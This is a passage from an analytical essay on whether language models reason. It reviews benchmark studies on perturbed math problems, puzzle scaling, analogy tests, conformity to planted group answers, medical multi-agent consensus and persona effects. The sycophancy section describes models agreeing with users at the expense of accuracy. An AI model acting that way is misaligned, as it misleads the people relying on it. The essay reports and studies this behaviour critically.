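A model that had learned the method should do about as well with new numbers as with old ones. GPT-4o did, but the two small models at the top of the table did somewhat worse with the new numbers. Changing only the names affected accuracy less than changing the numbers. The new numbers were slightly larger on average, but the researchers found that two models' arithmetic was nearly perfect in that range.

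The extra conditions make a problem longer. In one original problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. The harder version adds that the price drops to $0.30 after 25 minutes and that bills over $10 get 25% off, which makes the answer $18. Anyone would score lower on questions like this. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that scores fell faster than the number of steps grew, which suggests that the models were matching patterns. But the score of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, hardly changed.

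Adding an irrelevant remark to a problem lowered every model's accuracy. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

A child might do that too, because school problems rarely include unnecessary facts, and she may guess that the teacher wants her to use this one. o1-preview's answer to a question about Liam's school supplies is harder to excuse. The question gave today's prices, asked what Liam should pay now, and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, which is what the supplies would have cost last year.

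In 2025 Ivanova and colleagues objected that many of the differences in the study were not statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede this under their critics' preferred assumptions, but reject those assumptions. They hold that an ideal reasoner who truly understood a question would always answer it correctly, so any variation between versions counts against understanding. This is a much stronger claim than the one in the robustness argument. It is close to assuming that anyone who can reason will do so whatever interferes, and we don't believe that about pianists or councillors. They also expect that a grade-school student with real understanding wouldn't vary so much when only the names change, but they didn't measure this.

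The study is good evidence that the weaker models of 2024 relied heavily on familiar patterns. It is much less convincing about language models in general, because the two best models in the table lost little accuracy except when a remark misled them, and both are old as of October 2026.

### The same logic in different words

A purely logical reasoner would also ignore what a problem is about. In 2024 Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues reported that a problem's content affects how language models reason, as it affects people when they accept an invalid argument about roses because they already believe its conclusion. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) summarise this finding as greater difficulty with abstract or unfamiliar topics. They trace many of the models' biases to the training text, which contains the errors of the people who wrote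 it.

Recent models still show something similar. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described lines of imaginary people in shuffled sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob". The model had to say whether the person at one end of the line was in front of the person at the other. Replacing "in front of" and "behind" with "left of" and "right of" doesn't change the logic, but GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 70.9%. It said yes to 78% of the left-right questions, although the correct answer was no for half of them. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose from 81.4% to 86.2% with the same change, so the left-right wording can't simply be harder.

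Jiang and Zhai also used made-up words. Qwen3.5-27B scored 87.1% when an invented word replaced a comparison such as "taller than". When invented words stood for directions, accuracy on reworded questions was only 54.6%, little better than chance, even though the prompt explained how the words were related.

These models answered with little or no chain of thought. Their answers depended on the facts about the line, which is enough to count as some reasoning under the thin definition, but also on words that should have made no difference.

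### Puzzles that get longer

Another way to test the models is to make a problem bigger while keeping its words and rules the same. The best-known study of this kind is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), by a group at Apple that included several of the *GSM-Symbolic* researchers. It used four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

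To move a stack, the player moves everything above the largest disk out of the way, moves the largest disk, and then moves the other disks on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one more. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255, and ten take 1,023.

The researchers compared reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its chain of thought switched on, with ordinary models that answered more directly. The ordinary models did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, the reasoning models did better on harder ones, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, but the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight. Near that point they also began writing shorter chains of thought, though they were well within their length limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

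Lawsen (2025) replied the same month with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. He pointed out a mistake in a puzzle about actors and their agents crossing a river. The models had scored zero on versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution.

He also argued that the longer Hanoi solutions wouldn't fit within the models' output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for at most 12 disks. Some outputs had stopped partway, with a note that the pattern continued and that the rest was left out to keep the answer from getting too long. When he asked several models for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he admits he ran few trials.

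Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the impossible river crossings and the Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks. Their main result still held, because accuracy collapses at seven or eight disks, well before any limit. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models misjudged how much room they had. But with eight disks, the solutions typically went wrong after about 40 of the 255 moves, which looks more like a mistake than an attempt to save space.

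His programs don't settle the matter either. The Hanoi program is a standard exercise for beginners, so a model could write it from memory. A model that can write the program may still be unable to work through the moves itself, which is what the Apple researchers wanted to test.

A sudden collapse in accuracy need not mean that a model has reached the limit of its ability. Suppose a model gets each token right 99.9% of the time on puzzles of every size and never corrects a mistake. At ten tokens per move, its chance of perfectly solving the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, is 0.999³¹⁰, or 73%. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the chance is 0.999²⁵⁵⁰, or 8%, and with ten disks it is almost zero.

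Shojaee and colleagues tested part of this explanation. Models normally pick each token with some randomness, but DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still collapsed when the researchers turned that randomness off. This rules out bad luck in picking tokens as the cause, but ordinary errors remain possible because a model's most likely next token can also be wrong.

Accumulated slips can't easily explain the river crossing results, because the models usually failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve. Claude could make about a hundred correct moves with ten Hanoi disks, but only about four here. The researchers suspect that the river puzzle is rarer on the web than Hanoi, which would make familiarity more important than difficulty. Lawsen points out that each move in Hanoi is almost automatic, while other planning puzzles require searching through many possible moves. Either way, the reasoning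 models of early 2025 seem to have lacked something that a short planning problem needs.

### What can mask an ability in a model?

Slips and output limits are examples of auxiliary factors. Millière and Rathkopf identify three kinds that affect language models.

A model may fail a test because the test demands more than the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank tested whether models track grammar, using pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The models often did worse when asked which sentence was better than when Hu and Frank measured the probability each model assigned to each sentence. The question requires a model to comment on a sentence as well as process it, and many fluent speakers would similarly struggle to explain a rule that they never break.

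Sometimes a comparison between people and language models places the extra demand on only one side. Researchers had found that people handled sentences with several nested clauses better than language models did, but they had given only the people instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

Limits on computation can also cause errors. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can't solve some problems with many steps unless it writes something down along the way. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can instead repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to fill in the missing words in a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars to make lamps, and needs larger jars because the ___ "were too big". With a few rounds of processing the model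 favoured "jars", but with more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

Jiang and Zhai's questions about imaginary lines of people show how large this effect can be in a 2026 model. GPT-5.4 answered 77.1% of the standard front-behind questions correctly with chain of thought switched off, 97.7% with a little, and 99.9% with a lot. Nobody gave it the answers or taught it a method between these tests. Qwen3.5-27B, limited to 24,000 tokens, correctly answered every standard question it finished, but scored only 87.0% overall because it ran out of tokens on the rest.

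The last factor is interference between mechanisms inside the model. Researchers trained a small network on a kind of clock arithmetic, in which four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. The network memorised its training examples and also developed a general method, which they found by examining its internal workings. The memorised answers interfered with the general method, and the network kept failing on new sums until further training removed the memorised answers. Anyone who had looked only at its answers before then would have concluded that it had no general method.

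### An alphabet in a new order

It is often unclear whether a demand of a task is separate from the ability being tested. In 2023 Webb and colleagues tested language models on analogies between strings of letters. For example, if A B C becomes A B E, then M N O should become M N Q, because the last letter moves two places along the alphabet. On several new tasks of this general kind, the models did as well as the average person or better.

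Lewis and Mitchell then put the alphabet in a different order. Suppose the prompt says that the alphabet begins D K W B R T. If D K W becomes D K R, what does K W B become? The last letter moves two places along, from W to R, so B becomes T and the answer is K W T. The models did much worse on problems like this, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy.

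Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which models do badly unless they can run a program. On this view, the models worked out the analogy correctly and then miscounted. Millière and Rathkopf find this plausible. People have to keep count too, but it is easier for them because they can glance back at the alphabet on the page.

Millière and Rathkopf say that a demand is auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability in question. Counting clearly lowers performance here. Whether it is independent depends on how finely we define reasoning by analogy. Grzankowski and colleagues raise this problem of definition as another difficulty for the robustness argument. If the ability is noticing that the last letter moves two places, counting is a separate task, but if it includes applying the same change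 to new material, a model that can't move two places along a list has failed at part of it.

The wrong answers could help settle the question. A model that answers K W R has moved one place instead of two, and probably miscounted. A model that answers K W D has moved two places in the ordinary alphabet, from B to D, and ignored the new order. Webb's reply accounts for the first mistake but not the second.

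Blaming auxiliary factors becomes an excuse when the explanation fails the three checks that we applied to people and to the psychic. Anyone who suggests that a model miscounted has to show that it also counts badly elsewhere, and that its performance recovers when a tool does only the counting. If the tool also works out which letter should change, it has solved the analogy for the model.

A defender of the view that models reason can also excuse too much. Suppose a model fails at the Tower of Hanoi, and she says that its difficulty tracking the disks, its slips and its trouble following a long procedure are not failures of reasoning. She then has nothing left to count as reasoning except recognising the name of the puzzle.

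### One model, two scores

The same problem arises on a larger scale with harnesses, the software that surrounds a model. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made up of small game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context, the text available to the model at each step.

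A language model can't play a game without a harness, the software that shows it the screen and passes on its moves. The model was the same in both runs, and the lower score came from a harness too, so The Next Web's headline that OpenAI's number "came from a harness, not the model" is too simple.

The better harness may have revealed an ability or supplied one, depending on what it did. Millière and Rathkopf mention a student who can't solve a problem in her head but solves it at once with pen and paper. She uses the pen and paper only to record her working, and still does all the arithmetic herself. A calculator would do the arithmetic for her, so her answer would tell us little about whether she can do it.

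A harness that only kept Astra's notes available would be like the paper. One that picked out which earlier events mattered would be partly like the calculator, because deciding what matters is a large part of discovering the rules of an unfamiliar game. An experimenter could test how much the harness contributed by putting a weaker model in it. If the weaker model's score also rose to nearly 99.9%, the harness would account for most of Astra's success. If the score stayed low, the harness would have helped Astra use something that the weaker model lacked.

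The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models, which is sensible because every model then gets the same help. But a fair comparison isn't always a good measure of ability. If everyone has to do long division in their heads, the ranking may be fair even though many of those who fail could do it on paper.

### Successes that memory doesn't easily explain

The robustness argument explains a model's successes as memory, so it is weaker if memory can't explain some of them. Jiang and Zhai trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to answer questions about lines of people, and left "in front of" and "behind" out of the training. With one method, training on examples with the correct answers, the model reached 100% on the words it had practised. On "in front of" and "behind" it stayed at about 56%, where it had started, like the student who could pass only her own tutor's tests.

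The other method was reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct answers and for answering consistently when the wording changed. In the better of two runs, the model's accuracy on "in front of" and "behind" rose from 55.6% to 81.2%. Its average on twelve relations not used in this training rose from 61.4% to 87.6%. Memorised answers can't explain this, because both the words and the lines were new. The two methods used different data and amounts of training, so we can't conclude that reinforcement learning always works better.

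The model may not have learned very much, though. The questions are always about the two people at the ends of the line, and each of them appears in only one sentence. If Amy's sentence puts her in front of somebody, she must be at the front, and the model can ignore everyone else. This shortcut works for new words and new lines, so it is more general than a memorised answer, but it involves only a step or two of reasoning.

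New mathematics is a harder test, because a model cannot have memorised an answer that nobody has written down. In October 2026 OpenAI, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, released 722 manuscripts by a model that was not yet public. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A wrong step would make such a proof fail, so it is hard to see how a system could produce many that pass if it were insensitive to whether one step follows from another.

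There are still reasons for caution. OpenAI warns that the results without computer-checked proofs may contain errors, and outsiders can't test the model because they can't use it. The model may have combined methods from existing papers, although mathematicians do this too. We also can't learn from a collection of successes how often the model failed. If a system writes thousands of attempts and keeps only those that a checking program accepts, that program has done part of the reasoning, as a harness might.

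So some models can probably reason well about some very difficult problems. The mistake about Liam's school supplies is still just as strange, and success on hard problems doesn't show that a model will be reliable on an easy one.

### A thousand people in a line

Jiang and Zhai think researchers should test for reliability of this kind directly. The rule for ordering people in a line is the same for four people as for a thousand, so they count a model as competent only if it answers correctly at every size and in every equivalent wording. They asked each question twice, the second time with some sentences reworded, so "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy". With four people, GPT-4.1 got both versions right 97.0% of the time. With 1,024 people, its average accuracy was still 73.1%, but it got both versions right only 56.8% of the time.

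With a long chain of thought, GPT-5.4 was almost perfect up to 1,024 people. In a separate test with 2,048 people, it answered 94.0% of the standard questions correctly but only 65.0% of the reworded ones. That test also presented the questions differently, so the larger number of people may not explain the lower scores. With a shorter chain of thought, GPT-5.4 got 53.0% of the reworded questions right and wrote only a quarter as much on them as on the standard ones, similar to what the Apple researchers had seen.

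Jiang and Zhai conclude that even strong models lack the competence, and that a better score may only mean that a model succeeds over a wider range. They are right about the scores, but their standard of competence is very strict. For Chomsky, a speaker who loses track of an extremely long sentence still knows the grammar, since only her memory failed. Under Jiang and Zhai's condition, one failure at any size shows that the competence is missing, and no number of successes can show that it is present. They also warn against treating failures on these tasks as evidence that a model has no useful reasoning abilities.

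The shortcut also makes the failures harder to interpret. A model that uses it has to find one sentence among 2,047, so it may fail because it missed that sentence rather than because it made an error in logic.

GPT-5.4 seems to have a method that works over a wide range and becomes unreliable somewhere beyond it. If it had only been repeating answers from its training, it should have done badly long before 1,024 people, because the lines were new. But turning the sentences round should have made no difference if it had a general method that it always applied correctly. A user can't easily tell in advance where the method will become unreliable.

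## Do language models fail under social pressure as people do?

An experimenter can ask a language model the same question twice, once alone and once after several others have answered, and compare the results. Unlike a person, the model can start the second trial with no memory of the first.

### Asch's experiment in a prompt

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, adapted Asch's experiment for language models. In the prompt, they invite the model to a quiz with six other players and ask a multiple-choice question, such as who "she" is in the sentence "The chief encouraged the writer because she wrote a good book." The other players, with names like Mary, John and George, all choose the same wrong answer, in slightly different words, before the model answers. The researchers wrote the players' lines, so the players are confederates, like Asch's.

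The quiz had 3,299 questions of 13 kinds, taken from a public collection of difficult problems. Each model answered them alone, after six wrong answers and after six right ones. The models had to reply with an answer and nothing else, so they couldn't write a chain of thought first. They all date from 2023 or 2024. These are the results for four of the twelve, in percent:

| Model | Correct alone | Correct after six wrong answers | Correct after six right answers | Right answers lost | Mistakes corrected |
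|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.3 | 56.8 | 84.9 | 24.4 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 74.1 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 10.0 | 29.0 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 64.1 | 73.7 | 45.4 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 52.9 | 2.8 | 99.3 | 95.1 | 98.5 |

"Right answers lost" is the share of questions a model got right alone but wrong when shown six wrong answers. "Mistakes corrected" is the share it got wrong alone but right when shown six right answers.

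GPT-4o behaved most like a person. It usually resisted the group, as Asch's subjects did, and it followed the group's right answers about twice as often as its wrong ones. The players gave no arguments, so the model must have been responding to something in the questions as well as to the players. By the thin definition, that is a sign of some reasoning even under pressure.

Qwen2-7B, a much smaller model, copied the players almost every time, whether they were right or wrong.

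Llama 3.1-70B did the opposite of conforming. It was more accurate after six wrong answers from the players than it was alone, and much less accurate after six right ones. The effect was largest on questions about whether someone who follows a list of directions ends up back where she started. The model got 57.7% of these right alone, 96.7% after six wrong answers, and 8.3% after six right ones. It seems to have contradicted whatever the players said, which gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question whenever they are wrong.

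Weng and colleagues conclude that all the models they evaluated tend to conform. But one of their main measures is the size of the change in accuracy, regardless of direction, so a contrarian model can score as highly as a conforming one.

The share of right answers lost also overstates conformity. Randomness alone would have changed a few answers, and the measure counts any wrong answer, including one that none of the players gave. Llama 3.1-405B lost 10% of its right answers, or about 7 points of accuracy. Its overall accuracy fell by only 2.5 points, because it also gained about 5 points on questions it had missed alone. Some of the change in both directions was probably chance.

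### Easy questions and hard ones

Asch used lines that were easy to judge. The nearest equivalent in this quiz is a set of 300 questions that describe a person's movements through the day and ask when she could have gone somewhere else. Answering alone, five of the twelve models got at least 98% of these right, and none of the five fell below 96% after six wrong answers. In Bern, people conformed a third of the time on lines they could judge almost perfectly. So on the questions most like Asch's, these five models conformed much less than people do.

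GPT-4o conformed mostly on other kinds of question. Its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 34.0% at recommending a film to someone who had liked certain others, and from 65.0% to 29.4% at predicting how a typical person would judge the cause of an event. These are questions about what people like and think, so the opinions of six people are good evidence about the answer.

On some questions, GPT-4o showed little ability even without pressure from the players. On true-or-false puzzles about who is lying, it scored 55.0% alone, little better than the 50% expected from guessing, and 35.5% after the players gave six wrong answers.

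GPT-4o's ability to work out the order of five objects from clues is a better candidate for a masked ability. The model solved 69.1% of these puzzles alone and 55.0% after being given six wrong answers. This failure seems to pass the three checks we applied to people: the model often solves such puzzles alone, the researchers supplied the interfering answers, and accuracy recovers when those answers are removed. The first check is the least secure, because the questions have been public since 2022 and the model may have remembered some of the answers.

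The third check is easier for a model to pass than for a person, but passing it is also less informative. The experimenter removes the pressure by deleting six lines from the prompt, which returns the model to exactly the state it was in before. Its score without those lines therefore has to serve as evidence of both the ability and recovery.

### Players with a reputation

Weng and colleagues also gave the players a history. In one version, the prompt showed all six players answering five earlier questions correctly and then getting the current one wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 49.1%, compared with 56.8% when the players had no history. Giving more weight to people who have been right before is reasonable, but the prompt didn't mark the earlier answers as right or wrong, so the model had to judge them itself.

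In the opposite version, the six players had answered all five earlier questions wrong but now gave the correct answer. Llama 3.1-70B then got only 37.0% of the questions about people's movements right, compared with 98.3% when it answered alone and 93.0% when the players gave the correct answer without that history of wrong answers. The length of the prompt can't explain the drop, because the model scored 100% with an equally long history in which the players had been right.

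This passes the three checks better than anything else in the study, but it differs from what Asch found. His subjects gave up a correct answer because everyone else gave a wrong one. Here, everyone else had given the correct answer too, and the model still gave it up. A person who thought the others were fools would probably ignore them rather than change an answer she was sure of just because they agreed with her. It is also unclear whether the model treated the players as unreliable or simply continued a text that was full of mistakes.

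Another difference is that people conform much less when one player disagrees with the group and gives the right answer, while Llama 3.1-405B conformed more. When one player disagreed with five who had been right on earlier questions, the share of right answers the model lost rose from 15.3% to 29.7%. But the researchers had made the dissenter wrong on those earlier questions, which may have made the other five look more trustworthy.

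Weng and colleagues also sent the models a follow-up message telling them to re-evaluate their answer using their own knowledge. With this message, GPT-4o gave up 11.0% of its right answers under pressure from players with a good record, down from 37.9%. The message didn't contain the answer, so the model must have been able to find it. But the message also hinted at how far to trust the players, because it told the model to put its own judgement first. With the same message, Qwen2-72B gave up more right answers (45.0%, up from 30.5%).

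### Is it a mistake to follow the group?

A model that changes its answer in this quiz may be doing what a sensible person would do, like the councillor whose colleagues all disagreed with her. Suppose the model and the six players each get yes-or-no questions right seven times in ten, and all work separately. If all six players contradict the model, the same calculation gives odds of about 69 to 1 that they are right. The model should then change its answer, but an experimenter who had planted six wrong answers would mark the change as a failure.

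Whether deferring to others helps depends on how reliable they are. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, tested this with players of mixed reliability. They recorded a model's answer to each of 3,000 questions, then wrote answers for three to six players. Some players repeated the model's answer, and others gave different ones. The different answers were all wrong when the model had been right, but some were correct when it had been wrong.

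The five models tested were small, and the results were less dramatic than the title suggests. When Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model without extra training, could see the other players' answers, its score fell from 55.1% to 52.9% on reasoning questions and from 70.4% to 69.3% on knowledge questions. Its score on creative puzzles fell more, from 63.1% to 48.5%. Llama 3.1-8B lost about 15 points on reasoning, while the smallest model gained slightly.

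These small changes hide larger ones in both directions. When players who had always agreed with Qwen2.5-14B in earlier rounds gave it the right answer, it corrected 72.5% of its mistakes. When such players gave it the most plausible wrong answer, it kept only 54.0% of its right answers. A model that ignored the other players would keep all its right answers but correct none of its mistakes.

Song and colleagues find that the models lost more than they gained from the other players' influence, and treat this as a weakness. But they chose each player's behaviour at random from three types, only one of which was right on any given question. When the other players are right about a third of the time, a model that is right more than half the time should mostly ignore them. If the other players had been right nine times in ten, being influenced by them to the same degree would probably have raised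 the model's score.

The models' way of choosing whom to trust is easier to criticise. In this experiment, the models trusted players who had agreed with them before, whether or not the answer they agreed on was right. The models resisted these players less when the players were wrong. People also tend to trust those who agree with them, which works well only for people who are usually right themselves.

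The odds of 69 to 1 also hold only if the players worked separately. A team of software "agents" may consist of copies of a single model with different instructions. If the model tends to misread a certain kind of X-ray, all the copies will too, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, as it was for the councillors who all got their opinion from the same press release.

### A correct minority in a medical team

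Some developers build medical systems as teams of this kind. One agent acts as a radiologist, another as a surgeon, and so on. They give opinions on a case and discuss them, and then an agent combines their views into a decision. The system needs some way to detect when one agent is right and the others are wrong.

*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) reports that such systems suppressed correct minority opinions in 24% to 38% of cases, citing a study of 3,600 medical cases. This range seems to come from an earlier version of the study. The current version, *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), reports suppression in 5.11% of the audited cases, out of 14,400 cases run on six systems.

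Even the lower figure could hide a serious problem, because it is a share of all audited cases, including those in which the agents agreed or the minority was wrong. If a correct minority appeared in 20 cases out of 100 and the system overruled it in 5, the rate would be 5% of all cases but 25% of those with a correct minority. When the agents went on to a second or third round, the rate was 17% to 19% at the steps where the system combined their views or made a decision. More discussion may have raised the rate, or perhaps only the difficult cases reached those rounds.

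In one case, a single agent correctly saw that the ventricles on a scan were enlarged, but two others read them as normal and the system adopted the majority reading. In another, two specialists stuck to one answer about a pelvic scan, but the system chose a different answer because it came from the agent labelled "Radiology". Following the majority or the expert is reasonable when nobody can look at the scan again, but this system could have re-examined it.

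The discussion did little to help. In 98% of the audited cases, agents at some point repeated their first opinion rather than going back to the evidence. Zhu and colleagues found that the teams sometimes did better than a single model working alone, but many did worse where the single model was already good. Discussion helped the students working on Wason's card puzzle much more than it helped these agents.

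An AI auditor produced these rates, and it was somewhat too strict. When doctors reviewed 200 failures it had flagged, they disagreed with it on 48.

These failures only partly pass the three checks. One of the agents had the right answer, so the system could produce it, although an agent that is guessing will sometimes be right too. The majority is a plausible interfering factor. But the audit left the systems unchanged by design, so we can't tell from it whether they would recover if the final agent had to check the scan before counting opinions. It also isn't clear that this is conformity. The agent that combines the opinions may never have had a view of its own to give up, in which case it combined them badly rather than conforming as some of Asch's subjects did.

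### Agreeing with the user

Most people talk to a language model alone, so the opinion most likely to come up is the user's. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) traces it partly to developers training models on human approval. The paper cites earlier research on the problem, including work by Sharma and colleagues (2023).

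In this kind of training, people compare answers and say which they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Suppose a user asks whether a certain herb cures migraine and says she thinks it does. One answer agrees with her, and another politely says that the evidence is poor. A rater who knows about migraine will prefer the second. A rater who doesn't may prefer the first because it is more pleasant to read. The training therefore rewards accuracy when raters can check an answer, but it may reward agreement when they can't.

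Asch's subject wanted to avoid embarrassment in front of the people in the room, whereas a sycophantic model can agree with a user without wanting anything from them. Its training may have made agreement more likely, much as years of working for a touchy boss can leave someone with a habit of agreeing.

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of sycophancy in millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum, written before and after the release of ChatGPT. They could only estimate which comments a model had helped to write, using features such as length and how predictable the wording was. Comments that looked AI-assisted were more likely to echo the post they were answering. They also shifted from their authors' usual politics towards those of the post.

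People on the same side therefore reinforced one another more, and this effect was larger than the softening of replies to the other side. After ChatGPT's release, liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' more conservative, a shift about large enough to move a typical author into the most extreme 30% of their side. Most of this change came from people who commented less often, whose comments also showed more signs of AI help.

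This only loosely fits sycophancy. If a conservative asks a chatbot to help her answer a liberal post, a sycophantic chatbot should take her side, but the assisted replies moved towards the post. The model may have been following the post's text rather than trying to please anyone, or the user may have asked for a polite reply. Political questions also have no agreed correct answers, so the study can't show that the models reasoned any worse.

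A direct test of reasoning would use new questions with right answers and ask each one three times: with no opinion from the user, with the user favouring the right answer, and with the user favouring a wrong one. If the model is wrong only when the user favours a wrong answer, it has the ability to answer correctly and the user's opinion interfered. If it is also wrong when the user gives no opinion, the opinion was not hiding an ability to answer correctly.

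Like the six players, a model is sometimes right to give way. A user who says that her flight leaves from a different terminal than the model said probably has the ticket in her hand. Agreeing with her is a mistake only when the model has better evidence than she does.

### Does the right answer survive?

A wrong answer from one of Asch's subjects didn't show whether the subject had stopped believing what they saw, so an experimenter would have to ask them afterwards.

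Weng and colleagues selected 254 cases in which Llama3-70B had followed the group and asked it why it had chosen its answer. Its explanations acknowledged the others' influence in 160 of them, while GPT-4o's did so in only 17 of 258 cases. Similarly, the passers-by in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment were sure that position had not affected their choices. But a model's explanation is more text generated after the answer, and it may be no better than an outsider's guess, whether it acknowledges the influence or denies it.

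Some of the explanations are still informative. In at least one, Llama3-70B reasoned correctly to the right answer and then chose the wrong one. So it could reach the right answer when it wrote the explanation, though perhaps not when it first answered.

Researchers can also look at a model's intermediate steps, which they can't do with a person. A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. Researchers can use the numbers from a middle layer to work out which answer is ahead at that point. If the right answer is ahead through most of the layers and falls behind only near the end, the model has in some sense worked it out and then overridden it. If the wrong answer is ahead from the start, the players' opinions have changed how the model processes the question.

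Such a measurement can mislead, because the numbers from which a researcher could work out the right answer may not affect what the model does. To check, she can run the same question with and without the six wrong answers, copy a small part of the numbers from the run without them into the run with them, and see whether the model gives the right answer again. If it does, she has found a place where the pressure takes effect.

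This would be better evidence of masking than any quiz score. It would still not show whether the model had made a mistake, because a person who gives up her first answer because she trusts six colleagues more than herself also still has that answer in mind.

### Giving a model a party

Partisan loyalty is harder to create in a prompt than a majority is, because a model has no friendships at stake, but researchers can tell it to answer as a person who does. Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, gave eight models eight personas based on political and demographic attributes. The models then did two tasks from studies of people. They had to tell true news headlines from false ones and interpret figures about gun control, as in the experiment by Kahan and colleagues.

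Models with a persona were up to 9% worse than models without one at telling true headlines from false. On the gun-control task, political personas were up to 90% more likely to interpret the evidence correctly when the right answer suited their politics. For example, a persona that got 40% of tables right when the answer went against its politics would get 76% right when the answer suited them. The 90% figure is the largest effect, so it shouldn't be compared with the average gap of 9 percentage points that Stagnaro and colleagues found in people.

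Dash and colleagues also tried prompts meant to reduce the bias. These were largely ineffective, whereas a reminder to be accurate did reduce partisan bias in people.

Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They repeated four studies of American political opinion with ten models, using no personas in the main experiment. In one of the original studies, people read about an energy law, and those told that they would later have to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position. The other studies varied things such as how divided the parties were over an issue, or whether someone had politicised the science.

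The models did not reproduce the human pattern. Pate and colleagues compared how the versions of each study ranked among people and among models, either by support for the policy or by how much support had changed. Their measure is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if unrelated. GPT-4o mini scored 0.53 on the study of the energy law but −0.26 on a study of oil drilling and immigration, and averaged 0.24. Only three of the ten models gave enough answers to be included in all four studies, because the others repeatedly declined to give an opinion.

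The two results are compatible, since Dash and colleagues gave their models a political identity and Pate and colleagues mostly did not. A warning that you will have to justify your party affiliation can only work if you have one. Pate and colleagues themselves suggest that any motives a model displays may depend heavily on its persona.

The studies also measured different things. In one of Dash's tasks, models interpreted a set of figures, while Pate's models rated their support for a policy and the strength of the arguments. A model could misread figures in favour of its assigned party without ranking policies in the same order as the American public. Pate and colleagues tried demographic personas in one of their four studies, about fracking and nanotechnology, and the models still failed to match people. So a persona doesn't reliably produce human behaviour, but these personas and this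 task were different in kind from Dash's.

Models without personas are not necessarily more rational than people. In two of the studies, people's support for a policy closely matched how strong they found the arguments for it, while the models' support matched their own ratings less closely. The models may have been worse at using arguments. Or people may have been more consistent because they were more biased. They may have liked the policy first and then found its arguments convincing, as the students who disliked the cold teacher came to dislike his accent.

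It is also questionable to call the persona results motivated reasoning, because the model may just be playing its role accurately. If conservatives often misread tables that favour a gun ban, a model that plays a conservative well should misread them too. Similarly, an actor who is excellent at arithmetic may get a sum wrong on stage because he is playing a man who can't add.

An experimenter could separate acting from bias by giving a model the persona of a conservative voter and an unfamiliar table, then asking what the table shows and what that voter would say it shows. If the model answers the first question correctly and predicts the voter's mistake in the second, it has read the table and is playing a part. If it gets the first question wrong but reads the table correctly without the persona, the persona has interfered with its reading.

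The second model would pass the three checks, but only because a persona is easy to remove. Experimenters cannot remove a voter's politics and show her the table again. The human experiments left people's loyalties in place and offered them a dollar or reminded them to be accurate. The nearest equivalent for a model is a debiasing prompt, and on that comparison the models with personas did worse than people. The models also faced an obstacle that people did not, since the prompt asking them to be unbiased did not remove the instruction to imitate a persona.

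## How much does the human case prove about machines?

A model that misreads a table because its user insists on the wrong answer has made much the same mistake as a councillor who misreads one because her party leader is waiting. Her mistake doesn't show that she can't reason, so a defender of the model may say that its mistake doesn't show that either. This is the parity argument, and in full it goes like this:

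1. People fail at a certain task.
2. People reason.
3. So it is possible to fail at that task and still reason.
4. So a model's failure at the task doesn't prove that it can't reason.

If the first two steps are true, the rest follows, but the argument only removes one objection to the claim that models reason. Someone who answers true-or-false logic problems by tossing a coin will get many of them wrong, as people do, without doing any reasoning. Supporting the claim still requires other evidence, such as correct answers that memory and luck can't easily explain.

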